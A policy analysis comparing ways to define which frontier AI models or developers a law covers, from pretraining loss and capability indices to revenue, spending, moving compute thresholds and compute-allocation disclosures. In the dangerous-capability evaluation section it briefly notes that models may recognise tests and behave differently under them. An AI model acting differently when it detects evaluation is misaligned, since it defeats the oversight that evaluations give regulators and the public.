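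Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are more worried about this gap. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems within the cap. They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and because developers could add limits on later training once they had a common standard. Their other main worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so AI capabilities would jump if a company broke the limit or a rival stole the algorithms.

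Models with different architectures can also differ in ability at equal loss. The Ling team's sparse model, for example, was weaker at reasoning but better on other tasks. These differences are smaller than the effect of reinforcement learning. A loss threshold therefore corrects for most, but not all, of the compute that an architecture saves in pretraining.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

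Loss is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens differently. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 had one of about 100,000. With a larger vocabulary, the same text is usually split into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict.

Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a whole document, with a total negative logarithm of 1,170. The first model's tokeniser cuts the document into 1,300 tokens, and the second's cuts it into 1,690, or 30% more:

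1,170 / 1,300 = 0.90

1,170 / 1,690 = 0.69

The models predict equally well, but the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI's curve may have the same fault. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures do not correct for the change.

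A simple correction is to divide the total by the number of characters or bytes in the document instead of the number of tokens, which gives both models the same result. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI employees said that adjusting for this was not hard, and Ivanov made such an adjustment for all 19 models.

The choice of test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan holds that only the slopes of their loss curves can be compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is less than a third of GPT-4o's 0.904, yet Epoch AI scores the two models within two points of each other. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on, which rules out most of what is already public. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble such a test. Ivanov used three mixtures of web text, code and other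 material published after the models' training data ended, and found that the results agreed closely across the mixtures.

However, even a perfect common test favours models whose training data resembles it. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) abandoned loss as a measure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each combination of the public datasets and training recipes of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared them on ten benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes, including changes in architecture, made it 3.7 times as efficient. A developer who improves the data by replacing ordinary web text with selected material could make a model more capable without making it any better at predicting ordinary web text.

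### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer can easily stay outside a loss limit by raising its model's loss. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

A developer could use a subtler version, reserving 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token that never appears in the test. Every real token would then get 0.9 times its original probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. That increase would cancel almost five years of progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026. When customers use the model, the developer could block the meaningless token, which would restore the original predictions exactly.

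A competent auditor would find either trick. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to train the model a little more to see whether its loss falls suspiciously fast. They are less sure what should count as cheating, because a company might have good reasons for using an unusual dataset that happens to raise its loss. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

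A developer that uses less training compute usually gets a less capable model, unless it has found a better method. But a developer can raise the measured loss without making the model less capable, so a rule based on loss depends much more on inspection than one based on compute.

### Models that do not predict the next token

All the architectures that have challenged compute thresholds so far still predict tokens, so a regulator can calculate the loss of a sparse, recurrent, hybrid or looped model in the same way as for a dense transformer. The loss of a looped model depends on how many times its layers run, so a rule would also have to specify the number of passes, preferably the number that gives the lowest loss.

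A change of training objective is harder to accommodate. Larsen and colleagues mention multi-token prediction and masked prediction. Multi-token prediction is manageable because a model that learns to predict several tokens ahead normally still gives a probability for the next one. In masked prediction, the model fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. "Chocolate" is easier to guess when the next sentence mentions cocoa, so the average loss over the gaps is not comparable with next-token loss.

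A tester could get a comparable figure by revealing a document piece by piece and multiplying the probabilities, but the result depends on the order in which the pieces are revealed. Developers of diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over several rounds, usually calculate an upper bound on the loss instead. The true loss may be lower, so the bound can make a model look weaker than it is, and a safety limit based on it could miss a model it should cover.

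Text loss would still work as a measure after any of the architecture changes discussed so far, but it could fail if frontier models were trained on a different objective. Models that produce images or control robots, for example, may have no text loss. A count of operations would still work for such models.

### How a capability index combines benchmarks

A capability index measures the finished model, so it reflects any gains from reinforcement learning. Single benchmarks make poor thresholds because models soon score close to the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the MMLU knowledge test in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores.

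The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper supplies the model. Each AI model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%. Beyond that, scores can hardly rise, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all known scores. The research notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that a model can get a score from any subset of the benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link them.

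The resulting units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

An index of this kind would have sorted some models better than the European compute threshold does. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and scores 128 (range 115 to 131). DeepSeek-V3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁵, and its March 2025 version scores 136.5 (range 132 to 139). An index threshold of about 131 would cover DeepSeek's model and leave out Meta's, while the AI Act's presumption does the reverse.

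The ranges matter in law, however. Qwen3-Max scores 145, but its true value could be anywhere from 139.5 to 152.5, a span as wide as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A score also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's software with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and according to the notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A regulator would have to choose the tests, keep them secret and replace them as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR already report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

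An index can capture some of the computation that has moved from training to run time, because testers choose how long a model may reason. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.5 with a reasoning allowance of 32,000 tokens and GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting. But the score applies only to the setting tested, and a user with more money could pay for more computation than the testers used.

The 1988 benchmark committee did not combine its four scores because the right weights depend on the use, and the same objection applies to averaging a model's many abilities into one number. A model that is excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else could have a low index, but the harm it could do would depend on its ability in virology. Developers also have an incentive to make their models look weak, just as a computer exporter had good reason not to tune its software for a speed test.

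### Performing like a 10²⁶ model of 2024

An early draft of California's SB 1047 used performance as well as training compute to decide which models it covered. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The draft also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Later amendments dropped the performance test, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

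The clause was a sensible answer to algorithmic progress. If a new architecture let a developer match the reference model's performance with 10²⁵ operations, the law would cover the model without an amendment. The law still relied on the operation count in most cases and used performance only to cover models below the compute threshold.

No developer had confirmed training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so a court would have had to decide how well a hypothetical reference model would have scored. Training after pretraining makes that score very uncertain. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024 and had the same pretraining loss, but o1's score on Epoch AI's index is 14 points higher. By December 2025, 63 of the model versions on Epoch AI's list had reached 130, roughly GPT-4o's level, and 26 had reached o1's, so the law could have covered either group depending on the score the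 court chose.

Over time, a fixed performance threshold also comes to cover ordinary models. Only two versions on the list had reached a score of 130 by the end of June 2024. Eighteen months later, 63 had, including Gemma 3 27B, whose parameters take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and fit on a single data-centre chip. A legislature might want this if it thinks an ability stays equally dangerous however many people have it, but it would then have to accept a law that covers small developers as well as large ones.

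Because of the words "reasonably be expected", those developers also had to forecast their benchmark results to know whether the law applied. Meta managed this for one science test within its own family of models, but a newcomer with a new architecture has no earlier models to extrapolate from.

A clearer version would cover any model that scored at least as well as a named existing model on a fixed set of tests. That would remove the hypothetical, though the tests would still become less useful over time.

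### Testing for dangerous abilities

An evaluation for dangerous capabilities measures almost exactly what legislators want to know. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes threat simulations that cover much of an attack from start to finish. For biological weapons, novices would carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's contribution. Several developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which abilities will trigger which safeguards.

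Such a test can be applied regardless of the model's architecture, the number of operations or the training objective. Of all the metrics considered, it has the closest link to potential harm.

It is also slow and expensive. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the novices' success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual significance level. Researchers have to repeat it for each kind of threat, and a new model may be out before they have the results.

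An evaluation's result depends on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks of coding, hacking and AI research. One assumes little work on the prompts, tools and surrounding software that help a model act, and the other assumes somebody has optimised them. A trigger based on the first forecast would miss abilities that users find later. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 commentary on that model's release, raised this worry about the British government's test of the model, because the testers seemed to have had only shallow access, while users would have much more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

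Even an evaluator with deep access may not get a clear answer. METR saw confidential evidence for its assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, and much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. That arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary assessment, but if a law attached penalties to the result, a developer would want to contest the evidence and its competitors would want to see it.

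Pachocki expects that, as their loss falls, models will become more aware of when they are being tested. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so evaluations could become less reliable for the models that most need them.

The other limitation is timing. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts and forecast loss fairly well, but they can't put a model through a threat simulation until it exists. By then the company may already be using it internally, and somebody could steal it. Testing unfinished versions during training would give some warning, although reinforcement learning near the end can add abilities those versions lacked.

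If a law covered only the models that failed an evaluation, someone would have to decide which models to evaluate. Requiring a 400-person trial of every model would be absurd, and developers with something to hide would leave their models out if the choice were theirs. Loss could serve as a first check, since measuring it takes little compute. Running a million tokens of test text through a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than ten minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization. But a regulator would need a second indicator to catch a model like o3, which loss would miss because the model's strength comes from later training. Counting training operations takes even less work than measuring loss, because the developer already has the number before there is a model to test.

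## Triggers based on the developer and thresholds that move

A law can base its trigger on the company that builds a model instead of on the model itself. *California SB 53* (2025) does this in part. It reserves its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

A new architecture does not directly distort a test based on a company's accounts, because the accounts look the same whether its models are dense, sparse, hybrid or looped. It matters indirectly if it lets a company too small to meet the threshold build a dangerous model.

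### The case for regulating companies

Dean Ball argued against compute thresholds in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan propose instead that a law should apply to large AI developers and cover all their risky activities. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a legislature could count spending on compute instead.

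Proponents of developer-based triggers compare AI companies to banks. US law regulates drugs one product at a time because a drug does not change after the manufacturer ships it. Many banking rules apply to the whole institution because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. AI models, unlike drugs, change constantly, while the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly.

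A rule based on the company also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, should the developer count the repeated work twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all of that use training? In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case, a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because a covered model helped design it? That case is less far-fetched than it was in 2025, since METR now thinks AI is doing part of the research at Anthropic. States could also answer such questions differently, and California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

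Some dangers come from a developer's methods rather than from any particular model. If a developer found an architecture that cut training compute tenfold, a foreign government could steal it and build powerful models of its own. A threshold that applies to models does not address this risk, but a rule that applies to companies can require them to guard their methods.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split the research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

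### Whom a size test misses

Revenue includes money from customers but not from investors. A new company could raise billions, spend the money on training and have almost no sales when its model is ready. Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, a company whose sales rose sharply in February would not count as large until the following January.

A test of research spending would cover that company, but a fixed sum pays for a more capable model every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rises sixfold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation every year. At those rates, matching a $1 billion training run would cost about $120 million after one year and $14 million after two. The test would keep covering roughly the same few companies, while companies below the spending threshold built models as capable as the ones that had worried legislators.

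Adopting published methods also costs less than inventing new ones, because a company can skip most of the experiments that take up much of a frontier company's research budget. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million in chip rental, so a firm with a small research programme could complete several a year for less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. The legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may come to pose a catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

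A third measure of a company's size is its total computing capacity, which outsiders can estimate from chip sales and data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Caputo points out that regulators could tell which companies were scaling up because doing so required huge amounts of chips and energy.

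A fixed limit on capacity would become outdated much as the MTOPS limits did, since the computing power of those shipments doubled in a single quarter. Many developers also rent their chips, so officials would have to work out which customer controls which part of a data centre. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access requires this for Chinese customers.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

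A compute threshold can also move automatically. It could be set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, for example, much as the National Academies' panel suggested in 1991 for supercomputers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models fixed and moving thresholds would cover. Their method has five steps:

1. They project the world's computing for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the historical rate for training, 6.3, and another forecast's 3.4.
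2. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assume that each year's largest run uses between about 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of it.
5. They draw models at random in each size range until the compute runs out, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

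The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

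The stable last column follows almost entirely from the assumptions. In the historical pattern, the share of training compute used by all models up to a given size is roughly proportional to that size. The number of models within a factor F of the largest is then

number ≈ ln F / s

where s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. The middle of the assumed range for s, on a logarithmic scale, is about 16%. With F = 10 this gives 14 models, very close to the forecast. The growth of computing does not appear in the formula, so it cannot change the count. Concentration can: if the largest run used 5% of the total, the threshold would cover 46 models, and if it used 50%, about five.

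Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023. The actual numbers within a factor of ten were 7, 19, 16 and 11, and the median predictions were 12, 9, 9 and 9. All four results fall within the 90% ranges, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to data that included those years. A regulator should expect the number to vary by a factor of two or three.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run rather than the world's total computing. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, not far from Kumar and Manning's 24, and 235 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is less stable than in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI expects 11 in 2030 if trends continue, three if only one or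 two developers keep investing heavily, and 56 if investment spreads widely.

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ operations, but classed only 156 as notable. The forecasts may, however, overcount models above 10²⁶ if public estimates of training compute are too high for other companies' models as well as Anthropic's.

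A moving threshold still works when architectures differ moderately in efficiency. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, a developer whose design needs a seventh of the compute would still be covered when it matched the largest model's capability. A developer with an advantage as large as the estimated factor of 352 between LSTMs and early transformers would fall far below the threshold. If every developer adopted a better design and trained with fewer operations, a threshold tied to the largest recent run would fall too, but one tied to the largest run in history would not.

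### When the largest run is secret, or not the best

To apply a moving threshold, a regulator has to know how much compute the largest training run used, but Kaplan notes that AI companies rarely share such data. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models fell by about three-quarters after Anthropic's disclosure. If one of these had been the largest model, a threshold set at one-tenth of its estimated compute would have dropped from 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations to 7.3 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold, even though no company had trained a new model.

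Developers could report their compute totals to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only the threshold. But anyone could multiply the threshold by ten to work out the confidential total behind it, so the regulator would have to round it heavily. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time, so developers would at least know in advance whether the rules apply. This version would still depend on reports from foreign companies and from companies that keep their largest model for internal use.

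A threshold based on a developer's own training runs has a different problem when the largest model is not the most capable, as when Anthropic's Opus 5.5 overtook the larger Fable 5.1. If Nesov's guesses in the thread started by backslashN and in related posts are right, Anthropic's next large run would raise such a threshold from 3 × 10²⁵ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁶. A model trained with 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations would then no longer be covered, even though it would be as capable as before.

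One company's training run would also exempt its competitors' models, even if the run failed or used an architecture that wasted operations. A regulator could reduce this risk by raising the threshold only after tests showed that the new model was more capable than earlier models.

Kumar and Manning say the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A threshold that moves with the newest models makes sense if the concern is unfamiliar abilities. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after a larger one appears, unless defences have improved.

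### Requiring two conditions, or either of two

SB 53's main duties apply only if a developer meets both the compute test and the revenue test. This spares small companies, but it also exempts a model if either test fails. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fail the compute test, for example, so the law does not cover them regardless of the company's revenue. A law that required only one of the two tests would exempt a model only if both failed, as with an efficient model from a small firm, but it would also cover large companies whose models are harmless.

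Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an intermediate version, in which the law covers all of a company's risky activities once the company trains a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable exceeded that number, this rule would cover Anthropic's smaller models too. The rule would miss a company that stayed at the frontier without any run that large, which Kaplan thinks is possible.

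The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also tier its requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Both approaches still need a definition of a frontier developer.

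### Designation by the European Commission

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* lets the Commission designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
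- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses
- the number of registered end-users

Several of these criteria do not depend on architecture, but the parameter count does. It overstates how much computation a sparse model such as Kimi K2 does per token, and understates it for a looped model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a misleading parameter count need not decide whether a model is designated.

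The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market because of its reach once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This number is easy to check for a paid service, but it does not work for an open model that people download without registering or a model that a company uses only internally. It is also available only after release, and a model with few users can still be dangerous if one of them wants to build a weapon.

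Designation is the most flexible of these tests and the least predictable, because a developer below the compute threshold cannot be sure in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

### Disclosing how developers divide their compute

Training thresholds leave out most of a frontier company's computing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and said outside evaluators would monitor Anthropic's figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-led research took about 12%.

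*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for regular disclosures, verified by an independent auditor. A company would log every job on its chips and convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It would then classify each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish each category's share of the total. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Capabilities research includes experiments, data generation and the company's own use of AI for these purposes, much of which a training threshold does not count. A new architecture would not affect the count of chip-hours.

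The weak point is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define it precisely and that there are many edge cases. To avoid this problem, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company could still use that share to improve its models, but its competitors would see how.

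These proposals go beyond disclosure because they are meant to slow AI development. Tadepalli argues that research compute's role in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason for rules that restrict such compute. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

But a cap on the share does not limit the total. If a company's compute grew fourfold in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost as much as the 64% in the example. The cap would have to fall each year or apply to an absolute amount of compute. Even without a cap, audited logs would help with other tests, because they would show a company's total capacity and the size of its largest run.

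### The options compared

California's technology department must make yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The factors it must consider include whether developers can tell early that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The table compares the options on timing and verification and lists what would make each one fail.

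| Test | When the answer is available | Who can check it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Before training | Auditors; cloud providers in part | More efficient architectures or training methods; work moved to run time |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured after pretraining | Auditors with access to the model and unseen text | Gains from reinforcement learning; a different training objective |
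| Capability index | After training | Anyone who can run the model | Outdated benchmarks; more computation at run time than testers used |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | During or after training | Specialists with deep access | Models that recognise tests; better techniques found after testing |
| Annual revenue | Start of each year | Financial auditors | A capable model from a company with few sales |
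| Research spending | Planned in advance, confirmed after the year ends | Financial auditors, once the law defines AI research | Cheap copying of expensive methods |
| Total computing capacity | Before training | Outsiders roughly; cloud providers and auditors more exactly | Faster chips; capacity rented under other names |
| Fraction of the largest run | Before training, if the regulator publishes the line | Only someone with every developer's totals | A secret or wasteful largest run; a very large gain in efficiency |
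| Compute and revenue together | Before training | Auditors | Anything that breaks either test |
| Designation on several criteria | Mostly after release | The European Commission | Officials failing to notice a model |
| Compute allocation | Continuously, with a delay for auditing | Auditors with access to internal logs | Work that serves both safety and capabilities; growth in total compute |

Revenue best meets California's three criteria because it is a single figure that a company knows each January and that accountants already audit. But it is also the measure least related to what a model can do.
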